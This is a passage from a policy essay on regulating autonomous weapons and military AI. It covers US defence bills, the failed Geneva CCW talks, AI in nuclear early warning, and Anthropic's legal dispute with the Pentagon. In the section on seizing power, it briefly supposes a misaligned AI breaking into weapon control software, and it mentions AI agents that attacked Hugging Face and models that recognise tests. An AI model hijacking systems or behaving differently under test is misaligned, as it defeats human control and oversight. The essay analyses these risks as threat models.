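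Government evaluators inside American companies could supply better evidence, and China would need an equivalent that Washington trusted. Either country can begin before there is a treaty. A domestic inspection system reduces some of the danger by itself, and negotiators would learn from its operation which promises they could check.

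## The case for restricting autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons seem easier to regulate with a binding rule than frontier models. Armies already buy and use them, the law of armed conflict governs what they may be used to attack, and a legislature can attach conditions to a weapons programme. But a rule would still need a definition that covers the weapons people worry about and excludes those that almost everyone accepts.

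### Four hard cases

Many warships carry a gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar and, in automatic mode, opens fire without waiting for an order. The US Navy has used one called Phalanx since about 1980. An anti-ship missile that appears 20 kilometres away arrives in 67 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in 22 seconds at 900. Although the crew can stop it, the gun is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition because it selects and attacks targets once they have switched it on.

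Hardly anyone wants to ban autonomous guns that protect crewed ships by shooting at missiles over open water. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against very fast or massed attacks. These systems may attack only "materiel targets", meaning military objects and never people.

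A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles until there is a target to hit. It is not autonomous if an operator watches its video and picks the target, such as a truck. Israel's Harpy is autonomous because it searches for radar signals and dives on the source by itself.

Operators can also describe a target without pointing to it. Under a useful test in Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), an operator who specifies a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, but one who specifies only a model of tank has not. A munition sent against the column that crossed a bridge at noon is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same munition sent against any T-72 in the valley is autonomous. Because the classification depends on the order, an inspector could not determine it by taking the weapon apart.

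Suppose a pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone steers itself over the last 500 metres. A person chose the target, so this is guidance rather than autonomous selection. If the vehicle disappears into a tunnel and the drone attacks a similar one nearby, the software has selected the target. Schiff's bill would forbid the second attack because it would bar drones without a working link from selecting new targets. It would allow the first, even if a child had walked up to the vehicle after the link failed and nobody could call the drone off.

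Software that only proposes targets, with a person approving each strike, falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, however brief the approval. Suppose the software proposes 300 targets in a day and 15 are wrong. Checking each target for ten minutes would take 50 hours of officers' time. If they spent only twenty seconds on each, the checks would take 100 minutes, but they would probably miss most of the errors.

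A missile attack on a school in Iran this year killed 175 people, mostly young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed outdated information in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and the officials behind it. The site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker wrote that "people failed to update a database" and that others built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal. If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the attack.

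Gillibrand's bill would cover such software separately by counting target recommendation as a "high-consequence" use of AI. A very senior official would have to approve that use in writing before the armed forces relied on it. The four cases support Tan's view that the Pentagon's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. The usual definition sorts most weapons sensibly, but lawmakers need additional rules for weapons it covers that are harmless to civilians and for dangerous software it misses.

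### The law of armed conflict

The rules of the law of armed conflict that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

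Critics doubt that a machine can follow either rule. A sensor can recognise a tank by its shape and heat, but a man with a rifle is harder to classify. He could be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals, or a soldier trying to surrender, whom the law protects. Proportionality is even harder to judge because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The number of civilian deaths that could be justified in destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the bridge is being used for at the time.

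Military lawyers reply that the rules bind people, and that the commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before launching the weapon. They add that machines do not panic or take revenge, and that a machine can hold its fire until the situation is clear because it has no life to protect. The realistic alternative to a precise autonomous weapon may be an artillery barrage, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

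This reply is convincing as long as the situation stays close to the one the commander assessed. A commander who allows attacks on military vehicles along a desert road for the next twenty minutes can foresee nearly everything that might happen, but nobody can do that for a city district over three days. The legal argument therefore supports limits on time, area and type of target better than it supports a complete ban. Schiff's bill would impose such limits and require a weapon that could not finish its attack within them to stop until people had reviewed the situation.

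### Responsibility when a machine errs

War crimes generally require intent, or at least awareness of a serious risk. If an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance for a reason nobody foresaw, neither the commander nor the programmer intended it, and nobody can punish a machine. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was responding to the fear of civilian casualties "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

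Officers answer that war has always included accidents. When a shell falls short and hits a house, the army investigates, the state may owe compensation, and a careless commander faces punishment. Accidents involving autonomous weapons could be handled the same way.

Schiff's bill would try to close the gap by naming one accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, however much of the work AI had done. This would establish who is accountable, but it may not produce justice. The bill gives the role to the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who might be a general responsible for thousands of such weapons. A court would hesitate to convict that general for an error that no one could have predicted. Detailed records might help more, because investigators could use them to find out whether somebody had ignored a warning.

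### Reliability under unfamiliar conditions

In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the planes as missiles, and the crews had little time to question the classification. Machine-learning systems can fail in a similar way when conditions differ from their training, and an enemy will deliberately create such conditions.

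Testing helps, but it takes a lot of trials to rule out rare failures. If a weapon fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n

To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon's failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. A weapon that failed once in a thousand trials on average would have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving this. The result applies only to conditions like those of the test, and the tester may have to start again after a major software update.

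Defenders of autonomous weapons want to compare them with existing weapons and with soldiers, who also make mistakes, rather than with perfection. Simulation can also provide thousands of inexpensive trials. The comparison is fair, but average error rates don't show whether errors happen together. A thousand drones running the same software share its flaws and may all make the same mistake at once, while a frightened soldier's mistake is usually limited to that soldier.

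### Unintended escalation

If two rival navies had unmanned patrol boats in the same strait, one boat might swerve to avoid debris, and the other side's software might classify the move as an attack and fire. More boats could join in, and a dozen could sink before either admiral had read the first alert. Financial markets have had comparable accidents, when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow, but an exchange can halt trading for both sides, and rival navies have no equivalent authority over them.

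The military case for speed is strongest in defence. As the arithmetic for the ship's gun shows, a crew that insists on approving each shot may lose the ship. Unmanned weapons can also calm a crisis, because losing one kills nobody. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate.

Both effects are plausible, and there is too little experience to know which is larger. Leaders may also take more risks with unmanned craft because they have less to lose. A reasonable compromise would let machines shoot down incoming missiles but require a person's approval before they fire on another country's ships.

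### Cheap mass killing

Massacres have usually required many willing participants, but a few people could launch thousands of autonomous weapons. Ten thousand small armed drones at $1,000 each would cost $10 million, a fraction of the price of a modern fighter jet. If one in ten killed one person, a thousand people would die. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that such weapons belong in the same category as weapons of mass destruction.

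A ban on producing swarms that hunt people would leave fewer of them for terrorists to steal or buy, even if terrorists ignore treaties, as sceptics point out. It would help less if terrorists could adapt commercial drones using software from the internet. Sceptics also point out that defences will improve. The best defence against a swarm may itself be autonomous, because no crew could aim at ten thousand drones one by one. That is a good reason to exempt defensive systems from the ban, but not to permit swarms that hunt people.

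### Human dignity

All the arguments so far depend on what the weapons can do, and better engineering could weaken most of them. The argument from dignity applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that such a machine still should not decide to kill a person, because it only matches a pattern to a description and cannot understand that it is taking a life or choose to show mercy.

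Many soldiers find this unpersuasive. Landmines and bombs dropped from ten kilometres up also kill without regard for their victims' humanity, and the dead are no better off if a person chose them. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, refusing to use them would sacrifice civilians for a principle.

The disagreement is about whether the way someone decides to kill matters apart from the result, and testing a weapon can't settle that. People who think it matters have no reason to object to the ship's gun, because shooting down a missile violates nobody's dignity, but their argument does support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended such a ban since 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

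### Jamming and rivals

One military objection to nearly every proposed limit is that a drone that needs a human's approval is useless when the enemy jams its radio, as both armies in Ukraine routinely do. Allowing a drone to finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen would solve most of this problem. Both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect, although the cable limits where a drone can go.

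The other objection to restricting autonomous weapons is that adversaries will not abstain. If one side's weapons wait for approval and the other's do not, the slower side may lose soldiers and battles. As with frontier models, this is mainly an objection to a ban that only one side obeys. It is a weaker objection to requiring armies to test weapons and keep records, because those duties mostly apply before or after the fighting and unreliable weapons endanger the army that uses them.

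Armies sometimes give up a weapon before any of them has used it widely. In 1995, for example, the members of the CCW, the UN treaty on conventional weapons, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Giving up these lasers was easier, however, because they were much less useful than autonomous weapons are likely to be.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", lacks a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

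The vagueness is deliberate. American diplomats told other CCW members in 2018 that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. A captain exercises judgement about the ship's gun by deciding to switch it on in particular waters. The Red Cross prefers the phrase "meaningful human control". The two phrases differ because a person can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards.

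The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Supervised defensive systems like the ship's gun are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. LawAI lists these waivers among the notable AI subjects of the 2026 NDAA, Congress's annual defence policy law.

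A directive is an internal policy, so the executive branch can rewrite it without asking Congress. In a June memorandum, the president ordered an update and told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Putting the directive's existing wording into law would therefore matter, because the executive branch could no longer change it alone.

### What the Senate committee approved in June

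The Senate Armed Services Committee did this, and added more detail, in its draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that:

- human operators can supervise the weapon, and receive enough monitoring data to do so;
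- they can intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms let them take manual control;
- the system keeps records of its target selection data and logic;
- it operates in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy;
- testers check that it works as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The directive's review procedure would become law.

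The draft would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Democrats Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer had sought such a ban with Republican Ken Buck in 2023. The draft's ban covers the decision itself, so AI could still help to analyse warnings or choose nuclear targets.

The committee also supported wider military use of these technologies. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists permission to set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Safeguards and faster adoption can go together, since commanders are more likely to use weapons they trust. But testing takes time and staff, and it would fall to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

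### The bills behind the text

Most of the committee's language came from a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. Reed is the top Democrat on Armed Services, and Coons is the top Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence. The committee's Republican majority accepted their text into the draft. The committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

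The Senate version of that bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require weapons to allow supervision and intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a missile with no radio link and then argue that intervention was not appropriate given its design. The second phrase makes sense for fast missiles, but it lets the designer decide how far the duty applies.

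Other parts of Kelly's bill are firmer. Before a weapon able to attack without human supervision could enter service, a separate team would have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate it, and the testing director would then have to certify it. Major software updates would require retesting. The repository, modeled on aviation safety reporting, would record cases in which a system selected the wrong target even if nobody fired. These records could be valuable because near misses are more common than disasters, and people can learn from them without anyone having died.

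Other Democrats wanted more than the committee approved:

| | Autonomous weapons | Who must approve them | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee draft | Allowed with conditions | Senior officials, under the directive's procedure | AI may not decide a launch or detonation |
| Kelly | Allowed with conditions | Testing director, for unsupervised weapons | No separate rule |
| Schiff | Allowed within set limits | Three senior officials jointly, before development and before fielding | A human stays in the chain of decisions |
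| Gillibrand | Banned, with exceptions | An official of at least under-secretary rank | AI may not select targets or carry out a launch |

Schiff's nuclear clause is broader than the committee's because it also covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions. His bill would end the exemption from advance review for defensive systems that protect densely populated areas, where a missed shot could land on a house. Gillibrand's bill would normally require the Pentagon to notify the Armed Services committees 15 days before first using a new category of high-consequence AI.

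The committee's protections against domestic surveillance were also less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals, which the Arms Control Association says include a bill by Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Schiff's bill, for instance, would stop the Pentagon from using AI to track people's locations inside the United States without a court order or other legal requirement.

### From the committee to December

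The committee sent its draft to the full Senate by a vote of 18 to 9. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, Kelly voted against the draft despite its AI provisions, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran. They concluded that Kelly's provision, if it survived, would effectively override the president's June memorandum by keeping people involved in decisions to kill.

The Senate never passed the draft. A vote on 14 July to begin debate got 50 of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own bill eight days later. The House Armed Services Committee's version had included a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, next to one on rapidly deploying AI models. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both chambers' bills as attempts to check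 the Pentagon's power over policy. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final law.

The latest text is the negotiated bill of 8 December 2026, which the Senate Armed Services Committee describes as a product of its own draft and the House-passed bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day. The opening titles of the House version include several sections that promote autonomy, including one on standards for autonomous defences against small drones, one on autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and one that calls for a plan for drone-centred reconnaissance units.

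After the negotiation, the June draft is no longer a reliable guide to the bill's wording on human judgement or nuclear launch. The safeguards and the nuclear ban bind the Pentagon only if the bill becomes law with them in it.

### The Geneva conference

The international attempt to write binding rules reached its deadline in November. CCW members had agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a draft and revised it over several sessions. Forty-two states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from that draft, and by September 2026 more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

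Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be "another missed opportunity". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiation is a weak commitment, but even a cautious reading puts many more states in favour than against.

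The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Because the CCW decides by consensus, either could stop the other 126 members. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, supports a treaty and describes how the proposal shrank during the week:

1. A clear majority first backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
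2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, delegates considered a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

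The mandate they adopted gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". That is partly fair, since the experts' task has grown from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. But even if they finish on time, fifteen years will have passed since states took up the subject, and Russia or the United States could still refuse to make the result binding. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement watered down.

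The states that expected to gain most from the weapons could veto the rule. Vagueness about the danger does not explain this failure, since the weapons exist, armies are using related systems in current wars, and the experts had a draft to work from. Governments can therefore fail to agree on a binding international limit even when the danger is specific and present and most of them favour one.

Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, where no country could veto the text, as states did for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. But countries that dislike a treaty can stay out of it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined that one. The treaty still led its members to destroy tens of millions of stockpiled mines and made the weapon harder to justify in public. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia.

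## Where the military and existential arguments meet

Some people hold that the military and existential arguments describe a single danger, so that a rule on weapons would also protect humanity's future. The simplest way to prove this would be to show that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe by themselves. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) thought this unlikely in the near term, given the weapons' cost and how many could be made. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people, across several regions of the world, within a few years.

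Their conclusion depends heavily on cost. At the earlier figures of $1,000 per drone and one death for every ten drones, killing a million people would cost $10 billion. If a drone costs $100, half of the drones each kill one person, and delivery doubles the cost, the total falls to $400 million. Nobody has shown that the lower figure is achievable, but the 2023 estimate may not hold. The other links between the two arguments are less direct.

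### AI in nuclear command

Maas and colleagues thought AI much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe in combination with nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch could begin with a false warning and go through these steps:

1. A satellite detects heat, and software classifies it as a missile launch.
2. Officers compare the report with other sensors, such as ground radar, and decide whether to believe it.
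3. Commanders brief the head of state, who may have ten minutes or less to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less.
4. The head of state orders a response, and crews launch missiles that nobody can call back.

People have stopped this process at the second step before. In November 1979, a training scenario got into American warning computers, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five. Sunlight on clouds had registered as rocket engines.

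AI could weaken both of these checks. Software that merges every sensor into one assessment is quicker to read, but it can deprive officers of the separate evidence that showed the 1979 alarm was false. Designers have no real nuclear attacks to train a system on, so they must use simulations, which may not include something like sunlight on clouds. People also tend to stop questioning a system that is usually right.

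Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and people catch 99 out of 100 of them before anyone launches. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 per cent a year. Now suppose AI halves the number of false alarms, but people come to trust the system and catch only 95 out of 100. The yearly chance rises to 0.25 per cent.

AI outside the warning system could add to the danger. A government that believed a rival's AI could find its missile submarines or disable its command network would have a reason to launch early and on weaker evidence.

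AI might instead make nuclear command safer by giving leaders better information sooner. In the example, the risk falls below its old level as long as people still catch more than 98 out of 100 false alarms, so the outcome depends as much on how officers use the software as on the software itself. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But their agreement, like the nuclear clause in the Senate committee's June draft, concerns the decision to launch, and much of the danger comes from the warning that precedes it.

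The possibility that faulty warning software could start a nuclear war convincingly links military AI to catastrophe, but it is only weakly connected to the argument about superintelligence. A nuclear war could kill billions of people, though some would probably survive. The software would need neither general intelligence nor goals of its own to cause one. Pausing the training of frontier models would leave existing warning software in place, and better launch procedures would not restrain a superintelligent system that had other ways to act.

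### Fighting faster than leaders can follow

Two rival navies whose unmanned boats patrol the same strait could in theory prevent accidental battles by testing their software together, but neither will share its software with the other. Each wants its weapons to be predictable to its own commanders but not to the enemy, because an enemy who knows how a weapon reacts can bait it. Even a rule that makes a boat back away from a confrontation becomes a weakness once the other side discovers it. The two forces may therefore first interact fully during a crisis.

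If machines respond to each other within a second, they can make 300 moves in five minutes, before a head of state has reached a secure telephone. The fighting could then affect nuclear forces, for example if drones destroyed a radar that also detects missiles.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *N* be the number of soldiers' lives that a country saves by sending machines to fight, and *M* the number of people a nuclear war would kill. The machines cost more lives than they save if they raise the chance of nuclear war by more than:

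N / M

If machines save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the machines can raise the chance of nuclear war by at most 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000, before the expected deaths outnumber the soldiers saved. If unmanned weapons instead calm crises, even a slightly lower chance of nuclear war would save far more people than replacing soldiers with machines would.

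A battle between machines also does not have to become a war. Drones run out of fuel and ammunition, commanders can confine them to an area, and governments still have to decide whether to send more. An autonomous drone does not need general intelligence, so licensing frontier models would not prevent this kind of accident. Older remedies fit it better, such as the rules for encounters at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1972, which included a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. A similar agreement for unmanned boats could make the strait safer, but it would not reduce the risk from superintelligence.

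### Rivalry and unfinished systems

Fear of falling behind could lead states to use AI before it is safe, both in weapons and in the race to superintelligence. Suppose a year of testing would cut a weapon's chance of a disastrous failure from 10 to 2 per cent. Suppose also that if only one of two rival countries skips the tests, it becomes 15 percentage points less likely to lose a war, and the other becomes 15 points more likely to lose. A government that considers failure and defeat equally bad will skip the tests whatever its rival does, because skipping them raises its risk of failure by 8 points but lowers its risk of defeat by 15. If both governments reason this way, neither gains an advantage, and each has a 10 per cent risk of disaster instead of 2.

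The result changes if the military advantage is worth less than the safety. If the advantage were worth 5 points instead of 15, both governments would run the tests even without a treaty. So rivalry leads to recklessness only where being early matters a great deal, or where leaders believe it does.

There is some evidence of such pressure. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Maas and colleagues found in 2023 that many armed forces still lacked clear safety standards for buying and developing AI. But they also found reasons for delay, since armed forces are slow to change their organisation and habits, early accidents make them cautious, and much of their AI work concerned logistics and maintenance. In the 1980s, the United States spent ten years and $1 billion on a programme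 that aimed at full machine intelligence but did not achieve it.

Some people whose main fear is extinction want to restrict autonomous weapons partly as practice for restricting superintelligence. To agree on limits for either, governments would have to restrain a race between rivals who keep secrets from one another, over systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Autonomous weapons are also unpopular with the public and with most AI researchers, so they should be an easier place to start.

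By that reasoning, the Geneva conference was a bad sign, since states could not agree on binding rules even for the easier problem. But weapons may not be the easier problem in every respect. An autonomous weapon usually serves the army that owns it, so a military power loses something by giving it up. A government that thought nobody could control a superintelligence would lose much less by not building one. Success in regulating weapons also might not carry over to superintelligence, because inspectors who can examine a drone may not know how to examine a training run.

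### Weapons that could be used to seize power

Overthrowing a government by force has always required people willing to fight. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons would give plotters a force without officers who could refuse. Whoever controlled the software would control the weapons, whether that was a president, a few generals, a company's engineers or a misaligned AI system that had broken in.

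Of the four links, this one leads most directly to a permanent loss of human control. It also fits the argument about gradual disempowerment, in which a state that no longer needs soldiers has less reason to look after its people.

One objection is that a superintelligent system could gain power without existing weapons, so keeping AI out of armies would close only one of many routes. That is probably true of a system far more capable than people, but existing weapons would matter more to a less capable one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could break into another company's computers, but nothing suggests that they could have built an arms factory. Human plotters would also find a ready-made robot army useful, and they are a danger even if nobody builds superintelligence.

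Requiring that operators be able to redirect a weapon at any time is a common safeguard, but it could make a takeover easier. The weapon needs a communications link, and an intruder who captures that link can control the weapon. A weapon without a link is harder to hijack, but nobody can call it back. Engineers could reduce the problem with a separate channel that carries only stop commands, which would be of little use to anyone planning a coup.

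People worried about military AI and people worried about existential risk have some reasons to support the same measures, such as secure command networks and independent testing. But a law written for one concern would not replace a law written for the other. A ban on drones that hunt people would not cover nuclear warning software, and a licence for releasing frontier models might not cover a drone that runs on a small image-recognition program.

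### Anthropic's two exceptions

Both concerns came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

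In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Better engineering could one day resolve that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic similarly worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A more reliable model would make that second problem worse.

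Neither argument depends on any claim about extinction. People who think superintelligence is unrealistic can still agree that a language model should not choose whom to kill, and someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may think the Pentagon's use of today's Claude hardly matters.

The dispute comes closer to the existential argument on the subject of power. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is close to the fear that a small group could use machines to take and keep power. Anthropic also argued that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Hegseth linked the limits to "effective altruism", which he accused the company of hiding behind. Many people in that movement give priority to preventing human extinction.

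### The Pentagon's answer

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (March 2026) summarizes the Pentagon's position that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Hegseth had told officials in January to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them.

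A serious democratic argument supports this view. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's managers. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, objects to a supplier's "private veto over lawful operations". Michael also claimed that in December Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, a call no commander would want to make with a missile on the way.

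But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because Pentagon policy bans no type of autonomous weapon. "All lawful uses" could include a fully autonomous weapon that senior officials had approved. Manufacturers also routinely state what their products cannot safely do. An aircraft maker, for instance, sets a maximum speed, but an air force may exceed it in an emergency and accept the danger. The real disagreement was that Anthropic wanted its limits to bind the customer. Amodei told Michael more than once that if the Pentagon could not accept this, Anthropic would help it switch to another supplier.

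### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give way. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to provide Claude without limits. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

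The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it a day later. Congress created the power to make such designations in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive systems. Anthropic was the first American company to be designated, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

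Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" from a hostile supplier. Yet on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair procedure. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The government conceded that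 Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

In Washington, the judges first refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The D.C. Circuit's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called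 the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

Katsas's concern about design is harder to dismiss than Michael's concern about a remote switch. Anthropic cannot access a model that the Pentagon already has, but it decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and Lin saw no explanation of why those tests would fail. AI safety researchers could offer one, since nobody can reliably read a model's goals and some models recognise tests. The Pentagon's fear resembles a premise of the existential argument, except that the Pentagon suspects the developer rather than the model. But the same difficulty applies to every supplier's models, so it is a better reason to keep all frontier models away from lethal decisions than to exclude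 one company.

Neither case is over. A week after Lin's judgment, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The designation being challenged in the Washington court was still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court there to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the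 California case was also still open in October.

### What the Pentagon did instead

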